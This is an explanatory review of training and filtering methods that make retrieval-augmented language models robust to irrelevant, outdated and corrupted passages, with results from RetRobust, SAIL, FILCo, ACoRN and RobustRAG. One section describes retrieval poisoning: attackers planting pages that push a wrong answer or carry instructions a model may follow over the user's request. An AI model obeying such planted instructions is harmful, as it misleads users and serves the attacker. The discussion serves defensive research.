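# Training retrieval-augmented language models to withstand irrelevant, contradictory and corrupted passages: methods, guarantees and cost

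## How retrieved passages mislead a model, and what robustness means

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system fetches passages related to a question, and a language model, a program trained to predict how a text continues, receives them together with the question and answers it. Retrieval helps because the model's own factual knowledge is stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so it is patchy on rare subjects and starts to go out of date when training ends. Web search is the most familiar application. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) lists Microsoft's Bing Chat, Perplexity, Google's AI Overview and ChatGPT search as examples.

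Errors in retrieved text can mislead a model that relies on it. Google's AI Overview once suggested putting glue on pizza, an error that Xiang and colleagues attribute to unreliable content on indexed web pages. Most failures are less conspicuous, and even an accurate passage can mislead the model if it is about the wrong person.

### From question to answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named the method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a 2018 copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and used a neural network, called an encoder, to turn each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. A second encoder did the same for the question. The retriever then compared the question's vector with the passage vectors and returned the k highest-scoring passages, known as the top-k. *Retrieved But Not Reliable*,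 a survey by Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), still describes standard RAG as retrieval followed by generation.

For the generation stage, systems now commonly join everything into one prompt: an instruction $I$ (for example, to answer using the passages), the question $q$ and the passages $z_1, \dots, z_k$. The model produces the answer $y$ one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Each token depends on the whole prompt and on the tokens before it:

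$$p(y \mid q, z_1, \dots, z_k) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p_\theta\left(y_t \mid I \oplus q \oplus z_1 \oplus \dots \oplus z_k,\ y_{1:t-1}\right)$$

Here $\oplus$ denotes concatenation, $y_t$ is the $t$-th of $n$ tokens, and $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. Without retrieval, the formula contains no passages, and the model can use only the knowledge stored in its weights, which Lewis and colleagues call parametric memory.

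Every passage in the prompt can therefore influence every token of the answer. The original design of 2020 was more restrictive in this respect. In one of its two versions the model computed a separate answer distribution for each passage, and the system added these up, weighted by the probability $p_\eta(z \mid q)$ that the retriever gave to the passage:

$$p(y \mid q) \approx \sum_{z \in \text{top-}k} p_\eta(z \mid q)\, p_\theta(y \mid q, z)$$

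A passage with a retrieval probability of 0.1 could contribute at most 0.1 to the probability of any answer. Joining the passages in one prompt lets the model combine facts from several passages but removes that limit.

### A correct answer turned wrong

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, illustrate the problem with a question about an American soap opera: who is playing Jason on *General Hospital*? Llama-2-13B, an open model from Meta with 13 billion weights, answered correctly without retrieval: Steve Burton. The researchers then supplied a retrieved passage about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing Cooper Barrett, and the model gave a wrong answer. (Burton is still the right answer. In September 2026 Levinsky, in *General Hospital Comings & Goings*, reported that he had signed a new contract to stay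 in the role.)

Nothing in the passage was false. It was about an actor whose first name was Jason, and Cooper Barrett is a character in the same series. Those overlaps make the passage a plausible search result, because a retriever ranks passages by their closeness to the question and does not separately check whether they contain the answer. The overlaps also make it a plausible source for the model. Yoran and colleagues find this brittleness unsurprising, since ordinary language model training does not include retrieved passages.

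### Four kinds of bad passage

Classifying bad passages requires a definition of good ones. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, count a passage as relevant if it contains at least part of the correct answer and the surrounding text helps with the question. *Worse than Zero-shot?* (2025), which introduces a fact-checking dataset, uses a looser definition, under which a model must be able to infer the answer from the passage but the passage need not state it. *ARMOR* (2026), which studies multi-step reasoning questions, treats passages that fail both tests as inherent in standard retrieval, so their presence does not mean that a system is badly built.

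A random passage is unrelated to the question. Yoran and colleagues use the top search result for a different question, while *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) pairs each question with three passages drawn at random from the whole collection. If the Jason question comes with a paragraph about the Pyramids, the model should answer as it would without the paragraph.

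Low-ranked passages are harder to dismiss. Yoran and colleagues use the last result of a Google search, which ranks about ninth on average. Such a passage tends to share the question's subject and may even contain the answer, so the model has to check whether it concerns the right person and the right fact. Amiraz and colleagues argue, however, that irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking are more misleading than lower-ranked ones, because the features that misled the retriever can also mislead the model.

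*NOVA* (2026), a method for making a model's stated confidence more accurate, further divides on-topic but unhelpful passages by whether they share the question's entities, its relation or only its general theme. The Gerhardt passage arguably fits the relation category best, because it links an actor to a role, as the question does, but both the actor and the role are wrong.

Contradictory passages address the question but give an answer that is wrong or that conflicts with other passages or with what the model has learned. *Pandora's Box or Aladdin's Lamp* (2024), which classifies the noise found in retrieved documents, lists fake news and outdated knowledge as sources of such passages. For example, Billy Miller played Jason on *General Hospital* from 2014 to 2017, so a 2015 article that names him in the role was correct when it was published but is wrong now. For experiments, researchers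 often create the conflict themselves. *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation* uses a dataset whose misleading passages are correct ones with the key entities replaced by others of the same type. One actor's name might be replaced by another's, for instance.

When a retrieved passage contradicts a model's memory, either may be right, so the model should not ignore the passage as a general policy. It has to weigh the evidence, using dates, the standing of the source and the agreement among passages. Suppose a model learned during training that Miller plays Jason, and the search returns a 2026 article naming Burton. Here the passage is right, whereas memory is right when a model that knows about Burton receives the 2015 article. *FIDES* (2026) adjusts the model's word choices, correcting them strongly where passage and memory conflict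 directly and more weakly where the passage is merely irrelevant, so that the model then falls back on memory.

An attacker controls the content of corrupted passages. Tran and colleagues describe planted documents that serve as misleading evidence for a chosen wrong answer, and others that contain instructions, which the model may follow instead of the user's request. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an attacker who sets up malicious web pages and raises their search rankings. They assume the attacker may know everything, including the defence, the model's weights and the user's question. The attacker can inject a limited number of passages, which displace benign ones from the top-k, or rewrite passages already there.

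The clues that help with honest mistakes don't help against an attacker, who can forge a date or imitate a reputable source. Xiang and colleagues therefore do not treat rank or timestamp as reliable. The remaining defenses are to treat instructions inside passages as text rather than commands, and to prevent a small number of passages from deciding the answer. But neither a model nor a human reader with nothing else to go on could answer reliably unless the useful honest passages outnumber the planted ones.

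### A two-part definition of robustness

Yoran and colleagues call a model retrieval-robust if relevant retrieved text improves its performance and irrelevant text does not hurt it. The natural baseline is the same model answering without retrieval.

Neither condition is enough on its own. A model that ignored all passages would not be misled by the Gerhardt text, but it would also miss every cast change since its training. If it instead copied an answer from whatever passages it received, it would benefit from the good ones and fail on the rest.

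The definition measures harm relative to the model's performance without retrieval, rather than accuracy. If a model names the wrong actor without retrieval and the same wrong actor with an irrelevant passage, the passage has done no harm and the second condition holds. Researchers also average performance over many questions, so improvements on some questions can hide the harm retrieval does on others. Applying the definition also requires knowing which passages are relevant. Testers can tell from the reference answers, but a model in use has to judge from the text, which is hardest when a fluent but irrelevant passage offers a definite answer.

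There is also some disagreement about what a model should do when the passage is useless. Under the definition by Yoran and colleagues, the best response to the Jason question is still "Steve Burton", from memory. Amiraz and colleagues use a different test. They instruct the model to answer from the passage, or to output NO-RESPONSE if the passage does not contain an answer, and they define the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage $z$ for a question $q$ as

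$$DE_q(z) = 1 - p_\theta(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, z)$$

A model that answered "Steve Burton" from memory would count as distracted on this measure, even though the answer is right. Amiraz and colleagues anticipate this problem and use the score only to rank passages for the same question. Whether a model should answer from memory or abstain probably depends on the application. A service that must show a source for every statement has more reason to abstain than one that answers quiz questions.

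### Training, entailment and scoring

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, each pairing an input with a desired output. It adjusts the weights to make that output more probable. For RAG, the input is a retrieved passage $r_q$ followed by the question $q$, and the output is the correct answer $a$. Training minimises the sum of $-\log p_\theta(a \mid r_q; q)$ over all examples. Noise-augmented fine-tuning keeps this objective but deliberately includes irrelevant or contradictory passages in some examples, always with the correct answer as the target. One such example would combine the Gerhardt passage, the Jason question and the answer "Steve Burton".

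Adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of memory. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning reduces this by keeping the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. LoRA, a widely used variant, represents the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, an inner dimension of 8 reduces the number of trained entries from 25 million to 80,000. QLoRA, which Yoran and colleagues used, saves further memory by storing the fixed weights at lower numerical precision.

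An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, is a classifier that labels one text, the hypothesis, as entailed by another text, the premise, contradicted by it, or neutral. If the premise is the Gerhardt passage and the hypothesis is the Jason question with the answer "Steve Burton", the label should not be "entailed", and a system can set the passage aside for that reason. The model compares the hypothesis only with the premise, so an article from 2015 would entail the answer "Billy Miller" whether or not that answer is still correct.

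Exact match (EM) is the share of questions for which the model's answer equals a reference answer after normalisation, which usually removes capitals, punctuation and articles. It is strict: "actor Steve Burton" fails against the reference "Steve Burton". F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's words that occur in the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's words that occur in the model's answer):

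$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For "actor Steve Burton", precision is 2/3 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.8. The wrong answer "Steve Martin" would still score 0.5. Amiraz and colleagues use a more lenient variant of exact match, which accepts any answer that contains the reference as a substring. It accepts "actor Steve Burton" but would also accept "Steve Burton until 2012, now Billy Miller". Scores from studies that use different metrics are therefore not directly comparable.

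### Tested robustness and proven robustness

Suppose a search returns ten passages and an attacker can write one of them. Researchers can try known attacks and count how often the model still answers correctly. Accuracy under the particular noise or attacks tested is called empirical robustness. Xiang and colleagues warn that such estimates can be too optimistic, because a different attack might succeed where the tested ones failed. In AI security, attackers who adapted to a known defence have invalidated many earlier claims of robustness.

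A certificate covers all attacks within a stated limit. Let $P_k$ be the honest top-k passages, $k'$ the number of passages that the attacker controls, and $\mathcal{A}(P_k, k')$ the set of all retrieval results that the attacker could bring about. Let $M(r', a)$ be the score of a response $r'$ against the reference answer $a$. Xiang and colleagues call a defence $\tau$-robust on a question if

$$M(r', a) \ge \tau \quad \text{for every response } r' \text{ to a } P'_k \in \mathcal{A}(P_k, k')$$

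In question answering, the score is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, so a useful certificate proves that $\tau = 1$. Certified accuracy is the share of test questions with such a proof. For the same questions and the same limit on the attacker, the true worst-case accuracy is at least the certified accuracy and at most the accuracy under any tested attack.

The set $\mathcal{A}(P_k, k')$ is infinite, so testing every case is impossible, and the proof requires an answering procedure that limits the influence of each passage. RobustRAG, the defence by Xiang and colleagues, does this by having the model answer from separate groups of passages. This could also discard useful information, so certified accuracy should be read alongside clean accuracy, the accuracy when no passage has been corrupted.

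The guarantee holds only if the attacker controls at most $k'$ passages, and only for the questions on which it was computed, because the proof refers to their known answers. It does not depend on who wrote the text or why, so a certificate against one arbitrary passage also holds if that passage is an outdated article or the Gerhardt passage. But the correct answer must then come from the other passages. Xiang and colleagues assume that the model's memory is unavailable or unreliable, whereas Yoran and colleagues hold that the model should fall back on memory when retrieval fails.

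## Filtering passages and training examples by entailment

Yoran and colleagues devised a filter for developers who cannot retrain the model. The model answers each question twice, once with the retrieved passage and once without. An entailment model then tests whether the passage (the premise) entails the question followed by the passage-based answer (the hypothesis). If it does, the system returns that answer. Otherwise, it returns the answer generated without the passage.

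### A fallback on the answer without retrieval

The entailment model was BART-Large, a network with 407 million weights, in a version trained on the labelled sentence pairs of the MNLI dataset. With $a_z$ for the answer that used passage $z$ and $a_0$ for the answer without retrieval, the rule is

$$\text{output} = \begin{cases} a_z & \text{if } p_{\text{NLI}}(\text{entailed} \mid z,\ q \oplus a_z) \ge 0.5 \\ a_0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

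If the Gerhardt passage leads Llama-2-13B to answer "Jason Gerhardt", the pair should fail the test and the system would return "Steve Burton".

Some questions take several steps. To find where Isabella of Bourbon's father died, the model must first find out who he was. It writes the intermediate questions itself, and the system runs a search for each one. The filter then checks whether all the retrieved passages, taken together, entail each intermediate question and its answer. If any pair fails, the model answers the original question from memory.

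Yoran and colleagues tested the filter on Llama-2-13B, with four to six worked examples in the prompt. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real Google queries, the model scored 29.6 EM without retrieval. When each worked example included its top Google result, random passages reduced the score to 17.2, and the filter restored it to 29.4. Much of this drop came from the worked examples. When they contained no passages, the model scored 28.2 with random passages, even without the filter. Examples in which the passage always helps apparently encourage a model to rely on any passage it gets.

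A mixed prompt, whose examples contained either the top result or the lowest-ranked one, gave these scores:

| Dataset and measure | No retrieval | Top result | Top result, filtered | Random passage | Random passage, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (EM) | 29.6 | 40.6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 29.4 |
| 2WikiMQA (F1) | 32.0 | 53.1 | 39.0 | 17.5 | 32.0 |
| Bamboogle (F1) | 47.4 | 62.7 | 55.2 | 26.3 | 47.4 |
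| StrategyQA (EM) | 65.6 | 59.6 | 66.2 | 52.7 | 65.6 |
| Fermi (order of magnitude) | 27.7 | 25.6 | 27.4 | 13.8 | 27.7 |

2WikiMQA and Bamboogle contain multi-step questions like the one about Isabella. StrategyQA has yes-or-no questions that need common sense, such as whether Arnold Schwarzenegger could deadlift a black rhinoceros, and Fermi has questions that call for rough estimates. On the last two, even the top search result hurt performance. The filter prevented nearly all of this loss, largely by switching retrieval off. For 96.2% of the StrategyQA questions with a top result, the entailment model estimated the probability of entailment at below one third.

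The same strictness lowered scores where retrieval helped. On 2WikiMQA, the filter cut the score from 53.1 to 39.0, losing two thirds of the gain from retrieval. The entailment probability was below one third for 83.0% of the questions, yet retrieval had raised accuracy on those questions by 12 points. On Natural Questions, the probability hardly predicted how much retrieval would help, since retrieval added 11 points whether the probability was low or high.

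To find out why, Yoran and colleagues read 25 cases per dataset in which the entailment probability was low but the language model had answered correctly with the passage. In about half of them, the entailment model was wrong and the passage did entail the answer. In at least a third of the others, the answer or the intermediate steps were correct although the passage did not directly entail them. Yoran and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's ability to combine a passage with its memory. For example, an article might report that Steve Burton has returned to *General Hospital* without naming his character. A model that remembers the character can use the article, but the article alone doesn't establish the answer. A better entailment model would therefore recover only part of the loss.

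The effect of filtering on accuracy also depends on how well the model answers when it falls back to no retrieval. Llama-2-70B, a larger model in the same family, scored 38.4 on Natural Questions without retrieval. Filtering raised its score from 41.2 to 42.0 with the mixed prompt and the top result (four questions in 500), and from 31.0 to 38.0 with random passages. All these numbers are for models from 2023.

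The experiments covered top-ranked, low-ranked and random passages, but no deliberately false ones. A false passage would usually pass the entailment test when paired with the wrong answer it states.

### Looser tests of a passage

Later designs changed the entailment question or how the system handles uncertain cases. *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) prompts a language model with the passage as the premise and, as the hypothesis, the claim that the passage contains a clear and unambiguous answer to the question. The model replies "useful" or "useless". This requires no candidate answer, so the system can filter passages before generating anything, but a passage that supplies only part of the answer should still fail the test.

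*FAIR-RAG* (2025) instead prompts its filtering model to keep a document when in doubt and to count partial information as useful. For a question about Terry Richardson's age, the filter keeps a page about him that lacks his birth date but removes a page about Tony Richardson. This should preserve many of the passages that a strict entailment threshold discards. However, it also lets more distracting text reach the answering model, particularly text about the right person that gives facts other than the one needed.

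Entailment scores may also be unreliable outside short factual answers. *Faithful by Design* (2026) compared them with ratings of unsupported claims in summaries of clinical trials and found a correlation of −0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero. An invented claim can receive a normal score if it is medically plausible and contradicts nothing in the trial record. The summaries are longer and more specialised than the answers in a quiz dataset, so the result may not apply to names and dates, but it is relevant to using entailment scores to select long training answers.

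### Entailment labels in training data

The filter described above acts when the model answers. Yoran and colleagues also fine-tuned models, but they did not use entailment to choose the training examples. For multi-step questions, a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps. Where a dataset supplied the intermediate answers, as 2WikiMQA does, they kept only the solutions that contained them. For StrategyQA, which they treated as having only final answers, they sampled five solutions per question and kept one if all five reached the same correct answer. They read 50 of the remaining solutions per dataset and judged about 90% correct for StrategyQA and more than 95% for 2WikiMQA. They dropped single-step questions that GPT-3 could not answer. None of these checks establishes that the retrieved passage supports the answer.

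Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2023), in *SAIL*, used an entailment model to label the search results in their training data. They started from 52,000 instructions with responses written by GPT-4. For each instruction, they collected three results from DuckDuckGo and two from Wikipedia, then drew between zero and three of the five at random. The entailment model compared each result with the GPT-4 response. They labelled a result "informative" if its entailment score was higher than its contradiction score, and "distracting" otherwise.

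The researchers included the labels in the text that the model learned to produce. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B to write a sentence stating which search results were informative and which were distracting, and then to write the response. The model therefore filters the results itself, without a separate entailment model or a second answer at answering time. Readers can also see which sources it marked as informative.

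The labels are rough. Luo and colleagues report that most results were neutral towards the response, so a small difference between two low scores often decided the label. The comparison also measures agreement with GPT-4 rather than truth. If GPT-4 had written that Billy Miller plays Jason, an up-to-date article naming Steve Burton would probably have been labelled distracting.

The closest thing to a control in the SAIL experiments is a LLaMA-7B model trained on the same GPT-4 responses without search results. On two fact-checking datasets, adding search results left the control's average accuracy at about 59.3% and raised SAIL's from 66.4% to 68.3%. On 80 open-ended instructions, where GPT-4 graded responses relative to GPT-4's own, search raised SAIL's score from 84% to 90% and lowered the control's. On three multiple-choice datasets, SAIL was ahead throughout but gained less from web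 search, 1.2 points compared with 2.7 for the control.

This comparison does not separate the effect of the labels from that of the search results, because SAIL was trained on both. Luo and colleagues did not train a version with the search results but without the labels, so the gain could come from training on noisy results alone. Later work on fine-tuning with mixed passages makes that a serious possibility.

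*Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) directly compares fine-tuning on filtered and unfiltered data. The researchers had ChatGPT answer questions from five retrieved documents and cite them. A classifier trained on human judgements then rated whether each cited document gave full, partial or no support, which is close to an entailment label. The researchers removed answers with a low average rating and those that ChatGPT had marked as uninformative, leaving nearly 8,000. Models fine-tuned on this set produced better citations than models fine-tuned on the larger unfiltered set.

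The result supports filtering, but it concerns citations rather than resistance to bad passages. Huang and colleagues also removed both kinds of poor answer together, so the effect of the support ratings alone is unknown. They graded the citations with another entailment model, which favours training data selected by a similar criterion. In another comparison from the same experiments, citations improved much more than correctness. With LLaMA-2-7B on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions, the complete training method raised the citation F1 score from 65.6 to 73.6 compared with plain fine-tuning, but raised the share of correct short answers only from 40.3% to 40.8%.

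Evidence from related tasks supports this. In *Structured List-Grounded Question Answering* (2024), model-based filtering improved results for two models on four metrics while using almost half as many training samples. *VAULT* (2025) generated about 30,000 examples per retrieval strategy to train entailment classifiers and kept 6,000 to 6,600 after validation. On the Adversarial NLI dataset, with examples found by keyword search, filtering improved results by only 0.2 to 0.5 points.

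### Selecting by support, or by what happens to the answer

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also check for support, but apply the check elsewhere. *EviNote-RAG* (2025) has the model write notes on the retrieved text before answering, and during training it rewards notes that support the final answer. *S2G-RAG* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether the evidence gathered so far is sufficient and, if not, what is missing. It takes labels from a teacher model and discards those that clearly conflict with a cruder check of whether the retrieved page titles include the pages known to hold the evidence. This left 2,523 training examples.

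Other methods filter by the effect on the answer instead of entailment. *RPO* (2025) runs the model with and without retrieval and collects two groups of questions. The first contains questions the model gets wrong alone but right with a passage that contains the true answer. The second, which would include the Jason question, contains those it could have answered correctly alone but got wrong because the passage misled it. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) trains a component that selects evidence, and samples several selections and answers for each training question. It removes questions on which correctness hardly varies, since these are either trivially easy or unanswerable.

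Selecting passages by whether the model answers correctly with them finds passages that help in combination with the model's memory, which entailment labels miss. It also identifies the passages that mislead that particular model. However, a model can reach the right answer for a bad reason, and the resulting examples are specific to one model at one stage of its training.

### Training a separate model to extract the evidence

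At the end of their error analysis, Yoran and colleagues hoped that future work would examine how retrieval changes the probability of an answer, rather than direct entailment. Wang, Araki and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Filter Context for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used such a measure in a method called FILCo. It filters individual sentences, because even a relevant passage contains distracting ones.

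To create training data, FILCo scores the sentences of the retrieved passages with the help of the known answer $o$ and selects one. The researchers tried three measures. String inclusion picks the first sentence that contains the answer. Lexical overlap computes the F1 score between the words of a sentence and those of the answer, or of the claim in fact-checking, and requires at least 0.5. The third, conditional cross-mutual information (CXMI), compares the probability that the model gives to the answer with and without the sentence $t$:

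$$f_{\text{CXMI}}(t) = \frac{p_\theta(o \mid t \oplus q)}{p_\theta(o \mid q)}$$

If a sentence raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.6, its score is 3. A score below 1 means the sentence lowers that probability.

None of this is possible once the system is in use, because the answer is then unknown. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one model to output the selected sentence when given the question and passages, and a second to answer the question from that sentence. They did this with the 3-billion-parameter version of Google's Flan-T5 and the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2.

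The best measure depended on the task. With Flan-T5 on Natural Questions, string inclusion gave 44.7 EM, CXMI 39.9 and lexical overlap 30.0. On FEVER, a dataset of claims to verify, CXMI reached 95.8% accuracy. String inclusion reached only 80.9%, because FEVER's answers are verdicts that do not occur in the text. One FEVER claim states that people began to domesticate the horse around 2000 BC. Lexical overlap selects a sentence that contains this date but is about chariot burials, while CXMI selects the evidence for domestication around 3500 BC, which refutes the claim.

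With one retrieved passage, FILCo added 4.3 points on Natural Questions for Flan-T5 and 8.6 for Llama 2 compared with fine-tuning on complete passages, but only 1.1 and 0.2 on TriviaQA. Over six datasets, it added about 3 points on average for either model and shortened inputs by 44% to 64%. The gain on Natural Questions was much larger with five passages. Flan-T5 scored 47.6 with complete passages, 52.9 when it could drop whole passages and 61.8 with FILCo. Selecting sentences with knowledge of the answer gave 62.0, so the trained filter had little room to improve.

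Even with the filter, accuracy on FEVER fell from 94.2% with one passage to 91.4% with five. All the datasets drew on Wikipedia, and Wang and colleagues advise testing the method in other domains before relying on it there.

*ReFilter* (2026) inserts a small gate into the last three layers of a language model whose weights stay fixed, and trains the gate and a text encoder to make the correct answers more probable. The gate learns how much weight to give the retrieved tokens without labels for useful sentences, so there is no need to choose among the measures.

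### A compressor trained on planted errors

*Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Kim, 2025) trained a model to write a short summary of the passages instead of extracting a sentence. The answering model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, receives only the summary and needs no training. This is an advantage over FILCo for developers who cannot retrain the answering model, but a written summary can introduce errors that an extracted sentence cannot.

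Kim's method, ACoRN, sorts passages into three classes. Evidential passages contain the answer string, irrelevant ones are on topic but lack the information, and factual error passages, which correspond to contradictory passages, are on topic but wrong. The definition of evidence has the same flaw as FILCo's string inclusion, because a passage about Steve Burton's childhood would count as evidence for the Jason question.

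To build the training set, Kim retrieved five Wikipedia passages per question and planted errors in some of them. If $N \ge 2$ passages were evidential, each had a probability of $1/(N+1)$ of being made false, and the probability that all stayed intact was also $1/(N+1)$. A language model that fills in blanks replaced the answer in the chosen passage with a wrong entity. At least one passage with the right answer always remained.

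GPT-3.5-turbo then wrote the target summary from only the remaining evidential passages. The compressor, a T5-large or Flan-T5-large model, was trained to produce that summary from all five passages, so it learned to omit content that GPT-3.5-turbo was not given. This selection does not use entailment.

The summaries were about 6% as long as the passages. On Natural Questions with planted errors, the T5-large version preserved the answer string in 64% of cases where an evidential passage existed, compared with 50% for RECOMP, an earlier compressor that also writes summaries. On TriviaQA the figures were 64% and 63%, and RECOMP's final answers were slightly more accurate. Kim reports higher EM on all three datasets with the summaries than with the five uncompressed passages.

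Whether the planted errors contributed is a separate matter, which Kim tested by training a T5-large compressor without them. The table gives EM on the original test passages and on versions with additional planted errors:

| Compressor's training data | Natural Questions, original → noisier | TriviaQA, original → noisier | PopQA, original → noisier |
|---|---|---|---|
| With planted errors | 34.79 → 32.68 | 58.20 → 57.31 | 45.60 → 44.39 |
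| Without planted errors | 35.15 → 32.54 | 58.57 → 57.38 | 44.10 → 41.82 |

On all three datasets, the compressor trained with planted errors lost less accuracy when passages were noisier, as Kim emphasises. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA, this is mostly because its scores started lower, and the two compressors scored almost the same on the noisier passages. Training with planted errors clearly helped only on PopQA, whose questions come from a database of facts, and the benefit there was 2.6 points.

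In a more controlled test, the compressor received one evidential passage and one with a factual error. Training with planted errors raised EM from 47.71 to 49.12 on Natural Questions and from 68.84 to 70.20 on TriviaQA. On PopQA, EM rose only from 53.75 to 54.00, a difference of one answer among the 413 questions tested.

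## Fine-tuning on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages

Filters and compressors change what the answering model reads but not its weights. Yoran and colleagues also trained the answering model to use good passages and ignore bad ones without help from a second model. They named the result RetRobust, and studies from 2026 still compare their methods with it.

### The RetRobust recipe

For each single-step question, the researchers choose one of three passages with equal probability: the top Google result, the lowest-ranked result, or the top result for a different question. They put the passage before the question, and the target is always the correct answer. For the Jason question, the model might receive a page about Steve Burton, the passage about Jason Gerhardt, or a paragraph about the Pyramids, but the target is "Steve Burton" in all three cases. The loss is ordinary maximum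 likelihood, with no extra term for robustness. The training data contain no relevance labels, so the model has to infer relevance from the text.

For multi-step questions, each step becomes a training example of its own. Let $x$ be the question with the steps written so far, $r_x$ the passages retrieved for all of those steps, and $y$ the correct next step, which may be an intermediate question, an intermediate answer or the final answer. Training minimises

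$$-\sum_{(x,\,y) \in D} \log p_\theta(y \mid r_x; x)$$

The model first learns to ask who Isabella of Bourbon's father was when the question is where he died. A later example contains that first question, its answer and the passages retrieved so far, and trains the model to produce the next step. The researchers randomly choose again among the three kinds of passage at every step. If these choices are independent, an input with three passages contains only top results in 1 case out of 27 and no top results in 8 out of 27. The model therefore often has to continue correct reasoning from poor evidence.

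An error analysis suggests why noise at every step is useful. Yoran and colleagues read 240 cases in which the prompted model, without fine-tuning, had apparently answered correctly without retrieval but wrongly with a low-ranked or random passage. In 73% of them, the passage had in fact caused an error. With low-ranked passages on 2WikiMQA, 68% of the errors arose in the intermediate answers. On StrategyQA, 77% arose in the intermediate questions, so the passage had already disrupted the model's plan for answering.

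On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the low-ranked passage in 77% of cases, but in the random passage in only 37%. A passage can therefore mislead a model even when the model copies nothing from it, so a rule against copying would not solve the problem.

### Building and checking the examples

GPT-3 wrote the intermediate steps without retrieval, and the researchers kept only solutions that passed the checks described in the previous section. A correct final answer was not enough, because faulty reasoning can still reach the right answer to a yes-or-no question. For each StrategyQA question, they generated one solution by always choosing the most probable next token and four more with some randomness. If all five agreed on the correct answer, they kept the first. Five independent coin tosses would all match the correct answer only once in 32 attempts on average, but five solutions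 from the same model are not independent and can share a mistake.

The resulting training sets were small:

| Dataset | Questions | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2WikiMQA | 500 | 1,539 |
| StrategyQA | 414 | 1,584 |

Yoran and colleagues used QLoRA to train a separate copy of Llama-2-13B on each dataset, with five passes over the data, which took a few hours on one GPU. They contrast this with earlier work on making models ignore irrelevant context, which used more than 200,000 examples.

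One weakness is that the training data may include questions the model cannot answer. Yoran and colleagues dropped single-step questions that GPT-3 got wrong, to avoid training the model to make up answers. But GPT-3 has 13 times as many weights as Llama-2-13B and can probably answer many questions that the smaller model cannot. Yoran and colleagues acknowledge that the answer may be in neither the passage nor the weights of the model being trained. If such a question comes with a random passage, the example trains the model to guess confidently.

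*RA-DIT* (2023), published in the same month, also puts one retrieved passage before each question, but it makes a separate example for each passage, so a question with several passages appears several times with the same target. Its training data also include SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension dataset in which some passages do not answer the question, and the target for these is "I don't know". A model trained with this target on the Jason question and the Gerhardt passage would learn to abstain, whereas RetRobust learns to answer from memory.

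Fine-tuning can also train the model to judge relevance explicitly. *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG* (2024) compares fine-tuning on retrieved passages and answers alone with fine-tuning that adds an intermediate step in which the model identifies the relevant passages. Training on answers alone made models more robust to hard negatives, which are passages that look relevant but do not help. Adding the intermediate step improved results further. The SAIL experiments did not include this comparison, which suggests that relevance labels have some value of their own, although they have to be produced.

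### How much the mixture adds

To find out which part of the recipe matters, Yoran and colleagues trained two other versions of Llama-2-13B on the same questions, one without passages and one with only the top result. The table gives averages over three training runs, as EM for Natural Questions and StrategyQA and as F1 for 2WikiMQA:

| Dataset | Passage at test time | Trained without passages | Trained with top results | Trained with the mixture |
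|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | None | 34.1 | – | – |
| | Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 |
| | Lowest-ranked | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 |
| | Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 |
| 2WikiMQA | None | 42.2 | – | – |
| | Top result | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| | Lowest-ranked | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| | Random | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |
| StrategyQA | None | 69.8 | – | – |
| | Top result | 67.1 | 69.0 | 70.1 |
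| | Lowest-ranked | 66.6 | 68.1 | 68.6 |
| | Random | 66.6 | 66.9 | 69.9 |

RetRobust comes close to meeting both parts of the definition of robustness. With random passages, it scores within 0.6 points of the model trained and tested without retrieval, a difference within one standard deviation across training runs. Top-ranked passages add 11.6 points on Natural Questions and 24.7 on 2WikiMQA. On StrategyQA they add almost nothing, but they lowered the score when the model was prompted without fine-tuning.

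Training on the mixture helps mainly when the passages given at test time are random. Averaged over the three datasets, it beats training on top results by 3.2 points with random passages, 0.4 with low-ranked ones and 0.2 with top results. On 2WikiMQA, the model trained only on top results scored 37.5 with random passages, lower than the 40.4 for the model trained without any passages. This fits the earlier finding that worked examples with only helpful passages make a model more likely to rely on any passage it is given.

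But search engines seldom return passages as irrelevant as random ones, so a weaker retriever gives a more realistic test. With the top result from ColBERTv2, an open-source retriever that searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, the models trained on the mixture and on top results alone both scored 43.5 on Natural Questions. The mixture-trained model scored 0.6 points higher on 2WikiMQA and 0.4 higher on StrategyQA. Top results from any retriever are sometimes irrelevant, so training on them already includes some natural noise, which may be enough to prepare a model for the errors an ordinary search makes. If Amiraz and colleagues are right that highly ranked irrelevant passages are the most misleading, random passages are the easiest kind to learn to ignore.

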